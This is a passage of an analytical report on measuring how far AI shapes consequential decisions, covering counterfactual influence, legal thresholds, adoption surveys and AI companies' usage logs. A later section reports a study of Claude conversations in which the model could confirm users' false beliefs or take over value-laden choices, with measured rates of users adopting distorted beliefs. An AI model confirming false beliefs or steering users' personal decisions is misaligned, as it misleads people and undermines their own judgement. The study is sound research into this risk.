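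The remedy is to define D(0) as the decision that would be made without any AI output. Figures for single tools still help a manager decide whether to withdraw one, but they can't be added together. In the example, each vendor could truthfully report that its model changed fewer than a third of the refusals.

An AI tool may change the reasons for a decision or how quickly it is made. A judge who would have detained a defendant as likely to flee may, after seeing the tool's output, detain the same person as dangerous. Because the outcome is the same, this doesn't count as influence under the definition, although the new reason could affect an appeal. Speed is harder to set aside, because a housing benefit that arrives after an eviction is a different outcome from one that arrives before it. Analysts can include a deadline in how they define the decision, such as "benefit paid within 30 days",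 but they need to set it before counting so that they can't choose one that raises or lowers the share.

A faster decision on one case can also affect other people's cases, because staff can use the time saved to open another file. In a queue with limited places, like the 10,000 tips in the previous section, the tool can move one case up only by moving another down. A test that hides the tool's output for a single tip would miss this effect, so a study has to compare the whole queue with and without the tool.

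**No human would have handled the case.** Suppose a tax agency's software screens a million returns, sends 5,000 to auditors and accepts the rest unread. Without the software, staff would have read 20,000 returns and picked 1,000 for audit, including 600 of the software's 5,000. For returns that nobody would have read, D(0) is the agency's default of accepting them as filed. The software therefore added 4,400 audits and removed 400, changing 4,800 outcomes, or 0.48%, although the delegation rate is 99.5%. Comparing the software with inspectors who read every return would be unrealistic, because no agency would have hired that many.

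Sometimes the default makes influence high. A lender might offer $300 advances only because software makes them cheap to assess. If the software approves 6,000 of 10,000 applications, AI changed the outcome for those 6,000 people, who would otherwise have had no such loan. By this count, it didn't change the outcome for the 4,000 it refused, because they wouldn't have had the loan either way. They may well disagree, since software made the decision to refuse them, and the delegation rate of 100% reflects that better.

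### How the legal tests treat AI's role

Laws on AI decisions need a threshold for how large AI's role must be before duties apply. None of the main tests requires estimating D(0) across a set of cases, but each is closer to some readings of "shape" than to others.

US federal agencies must take extra precautions when an AI output is "a principal basis" for a decision with serious effects. OMB specifies that a use can meet this test with or without human oversight. Under Kupor's guidance on federal hiring, the test depends on what actually supplies the justification for the decision. An AI summary of an applicant's documents is generally not a principal basis if an official reads the documents and decides from them. If officials approve the AI's output without looking at the record, they come close to delegating the decision, and the output is a principal basis even though a human signed.

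Kupor's conditions for treating AI résumé screening as lower-risk also include a counterfactual one, that the official would reach the same result from the source documents. The most direct check would be to have officials decide a sample of applications without the AI output. But reaching the same result is not enough under the guidance. An official who approves the output without reading it is still using AI as a principal basis, even if they would have agreed with it, so the guidance treats cases of pre-emption as delegation.

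The phrase "control or significantly influence" comes from OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the memo that the current one replaced. Of the federal tests, it is the closest to counterfactual influence, though it sets no numerical threshold for "significantly". The 2024 definitions already used "a principal basis", although Brookings describes the 2025 change as a move from "control or significantly influence" to "the principal basis". OMB changed the wording in its lists of uses presumed to be risky. The presumption applied in 2024 to AI that controlled or significantly influenced a listed decision, such as parole, and in 2025 to AI that serves as a principal basis for one. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, judge that the two memos cover largely the same AI, although agencies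 reclassified some systems on the ground that they were not the principal basis.

Colorado's 2024 law used "substantial factor", meaning an AI-generated factor that assists in making a decision and is capable of altering its outcome. Because the factor only had to be capable of altering the outcome, the test was closer to asking whether AI was present than whether it influenced the decision. The 2026 act replaced this term with "materially influence", which requires the output to be more than a trivial factor and to affect the outcome. The act's main duties apply only to technology that meets this test (Mayer Brown, 2026). Its examples of affecting the outcome include scoring, ranking and recommending, so the test may not be counterfactual, although its wording suggests that it is. A credit score that a lender took seriously might qualify even if the lender would have refused the loan anyway.

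New York City's law on automated hiring tools covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds. Relying on the output alone is delegation, and overruling another conclusion is close to influence. The weighting rule fits neither category. If an AI score is one of five criteria weighted 20% each, it doesn't outweigh any of the others, yet it could decide every close contest.

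In the EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused a loan to a woman, named only as OQ, after receiving negative information from the credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. Had the court accepted this, OQ would have struggled to get an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would not have been the decision-maker and the lender generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score. The court based its ruling on the score's "determining role" in granting credit. PwC Legal, summarising this ruling and a later one, describes the test as whether the score is a decisive factor.

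The evidence for that role was an agreement rate. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is low, and Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the score counts as a decision because of this factual finding. But we can't tell from a high refusal rate how many refusals the score caused. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of 100 applicants with low scores. If it would have refused 90 of them based on their income and debts alone, then by the bounds formula the share of decisions the score changed is between 7% and 13%. If it would have refused only 30, the share is between 67% and 73%.

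The table applies the tests to two invented cases. In the "unread" case, an official approves the AI's recommendation without reading the file but would have made the same decision without the AI. In the "close call" case, an official studies the whole file, and the AI's recommendation determines the outcome. The entries follow from the wording of each test, and a court could disagree.

| Test | Closest reading | Unread, same result anyway | Close call that AI tips |
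|---|---|---|---|
| A principal basis (US federal, 2025) | Delegation | Covered | Unclear |
| Control or significantly influence (US federal lists, 2024) | Influence | Probably covered, as control | Covered |
| Substantial factor (Colorado, 2024) | Presence | Covered | Covered |
| Materially influence (Colorado, 2026) | Between presence and influence | Probably covered | Covered |
| Substantially assist or replace (New York City) | Delegation | Covered | Only if AI outweighs each other criterion or overrules a conclusion |
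| Draws strongly on a score (SCHUFA) | Agreement, as evidence of delegation | Depends on the pattern across cases | Depends on the pattern across cases |

The federal entry for the close call is unclear because Kupor's criteria conflict there. The file contains a justification for the decision, but the official would not have reached the same result without the AI. An agency that adds careful reviewers may therefore be able to stop treating a system as high-impact even though the system still changes the outcome of close calls. The agency's delegation rate would fall, though the system's influence might hardly change.

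## Adoption, as surveys of firms and workers measure it

At the end of 2025, about 18% of American firms used AI, 41% of American workers used it in their jobs, and 78% of the workforce worked at firms that used it. These figures all come from serious surveys and measure adoption, the loosest link between AI and a decision. They differ because the surveys asked different people different questions and counted the answers differently. Those choices also determine how much we can learn from each figure about consequential decisions.

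### Five surveys

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note from the Federal Reserve, compares the three main American surveys. The nearest European equivalent is a survey that Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, coordinates in 32 countries. The consultancy McKinsey runs the best-known global survey, and Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report its latest results in *The state of AI in 2026*.

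| Survey | Who answers | What counts as a yes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey (US Census Bureau) | Someone at the business | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | 18% of firms, December 2025 |
| Real-Time Population Survey (US) | Individuals | Generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, used for work | 41% of workers, November 2025 |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty (Atlanta Fed) | Executives | Any technology on a list | 78%, employment-weighted, November 2025 |
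| Eurostat | Firms with ten or more employees | Any of eight AI technologies, for any business purpose | Roughly 20% of firms |
| McKinsey | Staff at all levels, in 97 countries | Regular use of AI in at least one function | 89% of respondents, mid-2026 |

The Census survey is by far the largest. The Bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses each year and contacts a sixth of them every two weeks. Answering is voluntary, and about 10% of businesses responded over the winter of 2025–26, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026). The share using AI has risen since then, reaching 24.6% in the two weeks to October 4, 2026, and 25.0% in the two weeks to November 1, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page on which the consultancy Kent Applied tracks the Census data. The sample leaves out public administration (Census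 Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*, 2026), so these figures exclude courts, police forces and benefit offices.

The worker survey counts anyone who has used generative AI for work, however rarely. Only 12% of workers had used it every day in the previous week, though 35% had used it at least once.

The 78% comes from a much smaller survey of about 1,000 firms a month. According to *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), executives choose from a list that includes text generation with large language models, data processing with machine learning, visual content creation, robotics and autonomous vehicles. A firm counts as an AI user if its executive ticks any item. With the same list, the share was 71% in the UK, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia.

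McKinsey's sample is the least representative of firms in general. Of its 1,719 participants, 36% worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. McKinsey weights the answers by each country's share of world GDP, which corrects for too many respondents from one country but not for too many from large companies.

### What a change of wording did

Until October 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". The phrase was meant to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In November the Bureau replaced it with "in any of its business functions", and the share of businesses reporting AI use rose from about 10% to 17%.

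A government shutdown had interrupted the survey for six weeks in between, so some of the increase could be real. It can't be much, because the old series had risen by only 3.9 percentage points in the year to September. The reported rate more than doubled among manufacturers, many of whom were presumably using AI in the office rather than on the production line.

European data had suggested that the old question missed many firms that use AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that about 21% of the EU firms that use AI use it in production, while 35% use it for marketing and sales and 23% for accounting. On average, the share of European firms using AI for any purpose is five times the share using it for production. In early 2025, 7% of American firms reported using AI in production, and the economists predicted from the European pattern that 34% would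 report using it for any purpose. When firms were asked the new question, half that share did. The economists suspect that much of the difference comes from Eurostat's list of eight technologies, which may remind people of uses that a single general question doesn't.

The new wording measures adoption better, but it is not clearly better for studying consequential decisions. A lender's product is the loan, so a lender that used AI to approve applications could have answered yes to the old question. One that used AI only in advertising should have answered no, but now both answer yes. For hiring, the new wording is an improvement, because the old question didn't cover a factory's use of AI to screen job applicants, which isn't part of producing goods.

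The question changed again in October 2026, after an executive order renamed the technology. The new text, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduces in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026), asks businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI" and notes that this was formerly called AI. The Bureau also added examples such as forecasting and pricing. The share answering yes hardly moved, from 24.6% to 24.2% and then 25.0%. But according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026), 13.9% of businesses now say they do not know, up from 10–11% in late 2025, though nobody has established that the new name caused the increase.

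McKinsey has changed its definition of adoption more often. In 2017 it counted organisations that used AI in a core part of their business or at scale. In 2018 and 2019 it counted those that had built AI into a process or product, from 2020 those that had adopted AI in at least one function, and since 2025 those that regularly use AI in at least one function. A chart of the whole period therefore combines four different measures. The share rose only from 88% to 89% in the past year, and a series so close to its ceiling is of little use to forecasters. The Census series can still rise much further, and firms have become fairly good at predicting it. In late 2025 just over 20% expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% then did, according to TechInformed's account of a US government paper.

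### Does weighting explain the gap between 18% and 78%?

*Firm-weighted* figures count every firm equally, while *employment-weighted* figures weight each firm by its number of employees. The choice matters because employment is concentrated in large firms. In the US, 95% of firms have fewer than 50 employees and account for 27% of employment, while fewer than 1% have 250 or more and account for 56%. Since large firms are also the most likely to use AI, Allen concludes that differences in sampling and in the unit of analysis are probably the main reason the surveys' results differ.

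Allen published that note on April 3, 2026. On April 23, the Census Bureau released figures from a special supplement to its survey that can be used to test the explanation. In the supplement, 18% of firms used AI in a business function, or 32% when Bonney and colleagues weighted the firms by employment. Weighting therefore accounts for 14 of the 60 percentage points between 18% and 78%, and leaves 46 unexplained.

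The gap also remains when only large firms are counted. In the autumn of 2026, after most of another year's growth, only 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees told the Census Bureau that they used AI.

The executives' list probably explains some of the remaining difference, because someone who would answer no to a question about AI might still tick "visual content creation". But disagreement over what counts as AI can't explain all of it. In the executive survey, 54% of the workforce belonged to firms that used large language models, which almost anyone would call AI, and that figure is still 22 points above the Census figure for AI of every kind.

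Yotzov and colleagues point instead to who responds, arguing that the Census Bureau's respondents are typically not executives and may not know what their firm uses. The respondents who admit they don't know are too few to account for the gap. If every business that answered "do not know" in late 2025 had been using AI, the firm-weighted figure would have risen from 18% to about 29%. This explanation therefore works only if many other respondents wrongly answered no, which is possible, but neither survey's data can confirm it.

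The firms that take part may also differ. Nine in ten businesses didn't respond to the Census supplement, and the executive survey relies on managers who agreed by telephone to join a panel. Yotzov and colleagues show that their panel's sales and employment closely follow the national totals. This is good evidence that the panel represents the economy, but executives interested in AI may still be more willing to answer questions about it. For now, 32% and 78% are best treated as a range for the share of the American workforce at firms that used AI in late 2025, with no good reason to prefer the midpoint.

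### What firms and workers use AI for

The supplement also covered AI use in 15 business functions, including finance, human resources and customer service. Among firms that use AI, 52% use it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in information technology. Most use it in three functions or fewer. Since 18% of American firms use AI, about 9% of all American firms use it in sales and marketing.

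These functions are a poor guide to consequential decisions. Human resources covers both choosing whom to dismiss and writing the staff newsletter. Strategy may include deciding to close a plant, but it also includes summarising a competitor's annual report. None of the functions corresponds to deciding what happens to a particular customer, such as a borrower or a patient.

Workers used AI in their tasks at 23% of firms, or 41% when weighted by employment. In these firms, the most common uses of generative AI were writing or editing (85%), searching for information or technical help (50%) and analysing documents (47%). Two thirds of the firms using AI said it only assisted with tasks and neither replaced them nor created new ones. This describes how the work is organised, so a lender whose loan officers still do every task but rely on AI analysis of applicants' accounts belongs in this group,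 even if the analysis determines who gets a loan.

Workers used AI at 23% of firms, while 18% of firms reported using it in a business function. At least 5% of firms therefore had workers using AI but reported no use in a business function.

The supplement probably missed some use by workers as well. Its results imply that 41% of employees work at firms where anyone uses AI in their tasks. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of workers said they used generative AI for work. If both figures were right and covered the same people, every employee at those firms would have to use it. Counting only people who used it in the previous week, about six in seven employees at those firms would have to be users. The worker survey also includes government employees, whom the Census Bureau leaves out, but they seem unlikely to explain so large a gap. Either many managers don't know that their staff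 use AI, or workers overstate their use.

Surveys of workers also give different results. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?* reports a June 2025 survey of 1,163 adults, in which 27% to 29% of those with jobs used generative AI for work. The Real-Time Population Survey had already found a share of 31% seven months earlier.

### One hundred lenders

An adoption figure can be much higher or much lower than the share of decisions in which AI is present. Two invented markets, each with 100 lenders, show how.

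In the first market, 90 lenders use AI only to write advertisements, and the other ten don't use it. In the second, ten large lenders use AI in underwriting and together decide 80% of all loan applications, while the other 90 don't use AI.

| | First market | Second market |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders using AI | 90 | 10 |
| What they use it for | Advertising | Underwriting |
| Adoption, firm-weighted | 90% | 10% |
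| Loan decisions with an AI output present | 0% | Up to 80% |

A survey would rank the first market far ahead of the second, although AI plays no part in the first market's loan decisions. In the second market, presence is at most 80%, and it could be lower because the ten lenders may not run every application through the system. Influence there could be anywhere from zero to 80%.

Weighting by employment helps only a little. It can't correct the first market's figure, because lenders that use AI for advertising count as adopters whatever their size. It helps in the second market if the ten lenders have many staff. But software lets a lender decide more applications with fewer people, so these ten might employ only 30% of the industry's workers. The weighted figure would then be 30%, well short of 80%. This error is likely to be largest in the industries where AI has replaced the most human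 work.

Asking only about AI in underwriting would correct the first error. Adoption would then fall to 0% in the first market and stay at 10% in the second. Weighting lenders by the number of applications they decide would correct the second error. With both changes, the survey would give 0% and 80%, the right upper limits for presence.

In the spring of 2026, 33.9% of American finance and insurance businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI in some function. Based on that figure alone, the share of loan and insurance decisions with an AI output present could be close to zero or close to 100%.

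### What respondents don't know and what they don't report

Survey respondents can unknowingly misreport their use of AI, because it is often built into products that they didn't buy as AI. A survey by Gallup and Telescope in late 2024, cited by Brookings, found that about 99% of Americans used at least one product with AI features each week, such as a navigation app, but only 36% realised that these products used AI. Managers may know more about the software their company buys than these consumers knew about the products they used, but a clerk who has processed applications with the same program for ten years may not think of it as AI.

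The share of respondents who answer "do not know" doesn't measure this kind of ignorance, because a respondent has to suspect that the firm might be using AI to choose that answer. One who has never considered the possibility will answer no. The error matters most for decisions about customers and job applicants, because credit scoring, fraud detection and applicant ranking are often built into larger products from outside vendors. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) acknowledges that records of firms' spending also miss AI built into other software.

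Workers may also use AI without telling their employer. Allen cites early surveys in which much of the use happened without managers' knowledge or approval, but doubts that this still explains much of the difference between surveys, because executives now report such high adoption themselves. That is a fair point about the executive survey, but it doesn't apply to the Census survey, whose respondents report far less adoption and seem to miss much of what workers do.

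Unreported use can matter for consequential decisions even when it is rare. If a caseworker in a benefits office pastes a claimant's file into a chatbot against the rules and follows its advice, no survey of the office's managers will record it, and the caseworker may have good reason not to mention it in a survey of workers.

People probably used to feel pressure to under-report their AI use and now feel pressure to exaggerate it. When generative AI was new, many companies worried about security, so staff had a reason to keep quiet about using it. Allen suggests that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. Employees may feel it too, since McKinsey's survey includes a question on whether companies consider AI use in performance reviews. If people once under-reported and now exaggerate, some of the growth in reported use reflects a change in what they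 are willing to say. Allen thinks more research is needed to show whether this bias is large. One way to measure it would be to compare workers' answers with their employers' software records.

### Asking people about their own decisions

Half of the McKinsey respondents who use AI in their own jobs, the only ones asked, say that it helps them make better decisions. This is closer to measuring AI's influence than any adoption figure, but almost three quarters of those asked were executives or senior managers. They ticked statements that described their experience, without saying which decisions they had in mind or how many.

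Suppose 100 managers each make 200 decisions a year, and 50 of them say that AI helps them decide better. AI shaped 0.25% of the 20,000 decisions if each of those 50 managers changed one decision because of it, and 50% if each changed all 200. The survey result is the same in both cases. The true share could also be higher than 50%, because some of the other managers may have acted on AI-written briefings without knowing it. A manager whom AI led into a bad decision also has no reason to say that it helped them decide better.

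In the four countries that Yotzov and colleagues studied, executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28% did not use it at all. Most of their decisions therefore probably don't involve a long consultation with a chatbot. AI could still have large effects, since ten minutes can be enough to change a manager's mind about closing a factory. About nine in ten executives also reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over three years. This is weak evidence about decisions either way, because AI could change which applicants a bank refuses without changing the bank's sales per employee.

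Surveys could come closer to measuring AI's role in consequential decisions by questioning the people who make them, such as doctors, judges and insurance staff. General surveys reach too few of them. The survey that Brookings reports included 147 health care workers, 53% of whom used AI at work. With a sample that small, chance could move the figure by about eight points in either direction. The figure also covers health care workers of every kind, and the use they mentioned most was communicating with patients, not diagnosis. The same survey had fewer than 50 respondents from finance, insurance and real estate combined, and McKinsey's had 44 from insurance.

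Official surveys have enough respondents but classify them by industry. The Census adoption figure for health care, 27.6% in early October 2026, includes social assistance, so it covers day-care centres as well as surgeons. A sample of ordinary adults is unlikely to include a judge, and the Census Bureau excludes courts.

Surveys of institutions tell us more about particular kinds of decisions, but their results depend heavily on how they define AI. Brookings cites one study in which 18.7% of American hospitals had adopted AI tools by 2022, and another in which 65% used predictive models by 2023. Adoption probably didn't triple in a year. The first study found that hospitals used AI mainly to forecast demand and automate schedules, while the second counted predictive models, which hospitals may not all describe as AI. Only 61% of the hospitals with predictive models had checked the models'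 accuracy. This is worrying if doctors rely on them, but neither study measured how often doctors do.

Brookings also cites a survey in which 42.5% of American unemployment agencies used AI against fraud. The share of claims those agencies handle could be much larger or smaller, since California's agency handles many more claims than Wyoming's. The figure doesn't show whether the software stops payments itself or only suggests which claims an investigator should open.

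A more useful survey would sample cases rather than people or institutions. Researchers could pick ten recent decisions by each doctor, judge or claims handler and ask the respondent whether an AI output was available, whether the decision matched it, and whether they would have decided differently without it. Weighting each respondent by caseload would then give estimates of how often AI outputs are available across the profession and how often decisions match them. Answers to the last question would be much less reliable, because respondents would have to imagine judging a case without an output they had already seen.

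## Use, as AI companies' logs measure it

Survey answers depend on what people know about their own use of AI and are willing to admit. AI companies' usage logs are a more direct record, since they contain what people typed and what the model replied. Two companies, Anthropic (which makes Claude) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), regularly publish statistics from their logs. These statistics are better evidence of what people ask AI to do than surveys are. They are much weaker evidence about decisions, because the logs leave out every decision that people made without AI and seldom include what a user later decided.

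### From a conversation to a percentage

Suppose a loan officer pastes an applicant's bank statements into a chatbot and asks for a summary and any warning signs. Four steps turn that request into part of a published percentage:

1. The company draws a random sample. For the January 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a regular report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from consumer accounts. It also sampled a million records from businesses whose software sends requests straight to the model. OpenAI sampled 100,000 messages a month from adults' personal accounts and removed identifying details.
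2. A language model reads each item and answers set questions about it, such as whether the message is likely to be part of someone's job.
3. The model matches the request to an entry in O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks occupations down into tasks and activities. The loan officer's request might match a task such as analysing applicants' finances.
4. The company publishes only totals. OpenAI also adds random noise to its counts, so that nobody can work back from them to a single message.

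OpenAI counts messages and Anthropic counts conversations, so a user who sends 12 messages about one decision in a single conversation adds 12 to OpenAI's total and one to Anthropic's. The match in step 3 depends on the task, not on the user's job. A question someone asks at home about the right dose of a medicine could therefore match a pharmacist's task.

Mistakes in step 2 are hard to catch because nobody reads the conversations. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups run their own questions on Claude's logs. The groups first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. Anthropic describes the measures it introduced in January as directionally accurate but not exact, so they are more useful for comparing large differences, such as between coding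 and health, than for detecting a two-point change between editions.

### How much deciding people leave to the model

For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic had a classifier rate how much Claude could decide for itself in each conversation, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). This differs from how much of the work Claude did, since when someone asks it to translate a paragraph into French, Claude does all the work but has little to decide. Calculations, translations and question-and-answer exchanges score lowest. Websites, games and presentations score high because making them requires choosing among many possibilities.

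Sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, score 0.37 points higher on average than those in its general-purpose products. About two thirds of the gap exists because people delegate more to Claude Code for the same kind of task. A blog post, for example, typically takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth in a chat but a single instruction in Claude Code. The rest comes from differences in what people make with each product.

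Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people typically make most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most of those about how to do it. Few choices about how to write a program affect anyone's rights or health, but some do. If a programmer at a lender asks Claude Code to build a tool for screening applicants and doesn't specify a minimum income, the minimum Claude chooses could decide thousands of applications, though the log would contain only one coding session.

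The autonomy scale also does not measure stakes. A request to build a website for a birthday party would probably score higher than a question about whether to stop taking a medicine. If the average score rose, people would be leaving more choices to Claude, but these could all be minor ones, such as page layout.

Anthropic also surveyed Claude users for the June edition. Managers made up 23% of respondents, although management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Anthropic considers this consistent with managers using Claude for work other than management, and many respondents named judgement and managing people as things AI can't do. But the 4% could leave out some managerial decisions. A manager choosing whom to dismiss might ask Claude to summarise ten performance reviews, which a classifier could easily count as office work. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how many of managers'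 decisions involve AI.

### Asking, doing and expressing

OpenAI sorts messages by what the user wants. "Asking" messages seek information or advice, "doing" messages request a piece of work such as a draft or code, and "expressing" messages do neither. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used this split in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study of messages sent up to July 2025. According to OpenAI's summary of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, 49% of messages were asking, 40% doing and 11% expressing.

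OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), an update published in August, reports that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as outside it. "Asking" is still the largest category outside work.

Chatterji and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT provides economic value through decision support. The asking category, which seems to fit that conclusion, also covers much else. OpenAI told the classifier to count a message as asking whenever the user wants facts or advice, whether to learn something or to make a better choice. Its examples include what to look for in a health plan and who was president after Lincoln. The 49% of messages classified as asking is therefore not the share that support a decision. Some messages classified as doing also bear on decisions. For example, a request to rank ten job applicants could shape a decision more than most questions do.

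The data leave out many of the people who make decisions about others. They cover only plans that individuals generally manage for themselves, not accounts managed by organisations. If a bank gives its loan officers ChatGPT through a company account, the data include none of the messages they send through it. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, also excludes Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and the company warns that the figures probably underrepresent business and technical use. The figures are more informative about decisions that people make in their own lives, such as whether to take a job.

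### Conversations that could distort someone's judgement

*Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, comes closer to measuring decisions than either company's regular statistics. In it, researchers from Anthropic and two other institutions analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways a conversation with Claude could compromise the user's judgement: Claude might confirm false beliefs, or the user might leave moral judgements to Claude or hand over actions and decisions that depend on personal values. A classifier rated each as absent, mild, moderate or severe.

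The most common severe case, a potential to distort the user's beliefs, appeared in only 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, but that would be 76,000 a day at 100 million conversations a day. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. Since software made up about 40% of the conversations, the overall rate greatly understates how common the problem is in areas where people make personal decisions.

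The rate of fewer than one in a thousand is a share of conversations, most of which probably involve no serious decision, so it doesn't measure the share of decisions that AI shapes. The numerator also leaves out most kinds of influence. If Claude gives a patient accurate information and the patient chooses a different treatment because of it, Claude has changed a consequential decision without distorting anything. The severe rating also required a user to outsource many decisions across different parts of life, so someone who asked once whether to end a marriage and followed the answer would not qualify.

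Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) suggests how much the rate could leave out. It found that people asked what they should do in their personal lives in about 38,000 of 639,000 users' conversations, or 6%. Just over half of those concerned health or careers. At these rates, users would seek guidance in about 6,000 of every 100,000 conversations, and 76 would show severe potential to distort beliefs. If Claude's advice changed what people did in one in ten of the guidance conversations, it would change 600 decisions, about eight times the number of severe cases. The one in ten is invented, because the true figure can't be found in the logs.

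A conversation with severe potential may also change no decision, since a user can form a false belief and never act on it. The researchers therefore searched separately for signs of actual harm, such as a user returning to say they regretted sending a message Claude had written. They found that users adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and took actions at odds with their values in 0.018%. They consider these figures likely lower bounds, because people who regret following Claude's advice may not come back to say so.

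The classifier's ratings were also approximate. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale had only four levels, so the classifier and the human could still often disagree about whether a case was severe or moderate. An initial filter discarded slightly more than a tenth of the conversations that should have been rated.

### Why a task is not a decision

Researchers often combine usage logs with lists of occupational tasks to measure how exposed a job is to AI. *Theoretical exposure* is the share of a job's tasks that a language model could do. *Observed exposure* is the share that Anthropic already sees people doing with Claude. In the June edition, Anthropic added *reported exposure*, the share of their own tasks that survey respondents say AI could do entirely on its own. Reported exposure was consistently higher than observed exposure and lower than theoretical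 exposure. More than a third of respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year.

None of these measures gives the share of a job's decisions that AI shapes. Suppose a loan officer's job consists of 20 tasks, one of which is approving or refusing loans. At one bank, AI does the other 19, such as scheduling appointments and writing to customers, and the officer makes every lending decision alone. At another, AI approves and refuses the loans and the officer does everything else.

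| | First bank | Second bank |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI does | 19 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Share of tasks | 95% | 5% |
| Lending decisions that AI makes | 0% | 100% |

Weighting tasks by the time they take wouldn't solve the problem, because approving a loan may take a minute while preparing the file takes an hour. A task such as "assess applicants" can also involve thousands of decisions a year, and AI might affect all of them or very few. Theoretical and reported exposure both concern what AI could do, so they can rise when a better model comes out, before anyone uses it.

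Researchers can still use exposure measures to choose which occupations to study. An occupation is a good candidate for a study of the decisions themselves if its workers make serious decisions about others and people already use Claude for many of its tasks.

### What the logs leave out

Most log statistics don't show what is at stake in a conversation. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*. Their team at Stanford, one of the three outside groups, had a model rate 249,834 Claude conversations by how hard the outcome would be to undo, who would see it and how much damage an error could do. The 34% of conversations that had no task to rate were left out of the percentages. Of the rest, the model rated 44% as consequential and 12% as high-stakes. These top two categories made up 56% of the conversations with a task, or about 37% of all conversations.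 Anthropic wrote in its summary of the study that over half of Claude conversations involved consequential tasks, without mentioning the exclusion.

Shao and colleagues also use "consequential" more loosely than the legal definitions do. Their examples include a client email that needs careful wording and a quarterly report to management, neither of which has to involve a decision that seriously affects anyone. But they told the model to set aside questions and answers that produce no document or other output, which could have excluded a patient asking whether to stop taking a medicine. The 37% could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of the share of conversations that bear on a consequential decision.

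For each question, the team also checked the model's answers against human ones on only ten public conversations. The two agreed 56% of the time at first, and the team reworded the questions until the answers always matched. Because the same conversations guided the rewording, this agreement is weak evidence that the model rated the other quarter of a million accurately.

Logs contain even less information about what happened after the conversation. Shao and colleagues found that users took Claude's output without changes in 21% of the lowest-stakes conversations and 13% of the highest-stakes ones. This suggests that people take more care when the stakes are higher, but it doesn't show who made the decision. A manager might get the idea of dismissing an employee from Claude, then rewrite every sentence of the dismissal letter Claude drafted. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show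 whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead.

Chatbot logs also miss the mortgage underwriting programs, credit scores and applicant rankings described earlier, because nobody has to open a chatbot to use them. Some businesses build language models into their own software, and the requests this software sends can appear in the model provider's records. But the records Anthropic analyses are separate pairs of one request and one reply, with nothing to connect them. If a lender's software sends Claude five requests about one applicant, an analyst can't tell that they belong to the same case.

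Each company's figures cover only its own users, and the two groups of users differ. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compared data from OpenAI and Anthropic and found that making decisions and interpreting information rank very high among the uses of ChatGPT, while advising and teaching also rank high for Claude. About 30% of the people in Anthropic's survey had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers. Adding the two sets of figures would not solve this, because the companies count different things and many people may use both products.

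Trends can mislead even within one company's data. The share of Claude conversations in which users handed Claude a task to complete with little back-and-forth rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. Extrapolating from the first two figures would have given about 44% for November. In the meantime, Anthropic had added new features to Claude and changed the model it used to classify conversations, though it says such changes usually have modest effects.

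Both companies benefit if the public believes that people use their products for valuable work and remain in charge of it. OpenAI presented its 2025 findings alongside an argument that access to AI should be a basic right. These interests don't make the numbers wrong, and Anthropic has published unflattering ones, including those in *Who's in Charge?*. But each company decides what to measure in its logs and which results to release. Anthropic's programme for outside researchers helps because its contracts let them publish inconvenient findings, but they never saw the raw conversations, and Anthropic chose groups it already had relationships with.

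### Linking logs to surveys and outcomes

Linking logs to other information about the same people would narrow some of these gaps. For the June survey, Anthropic linked the answers of about 9,700 users to a sample of up to 20 sessions each, so it could compare how people used Claude with what they said about their work. For example, those who handed over more whole tasks were more optimistic about their pay and job security. But the sample excluded people with fewer than five sessions, and the survey asked about jobs and tasks, not particular decisions.

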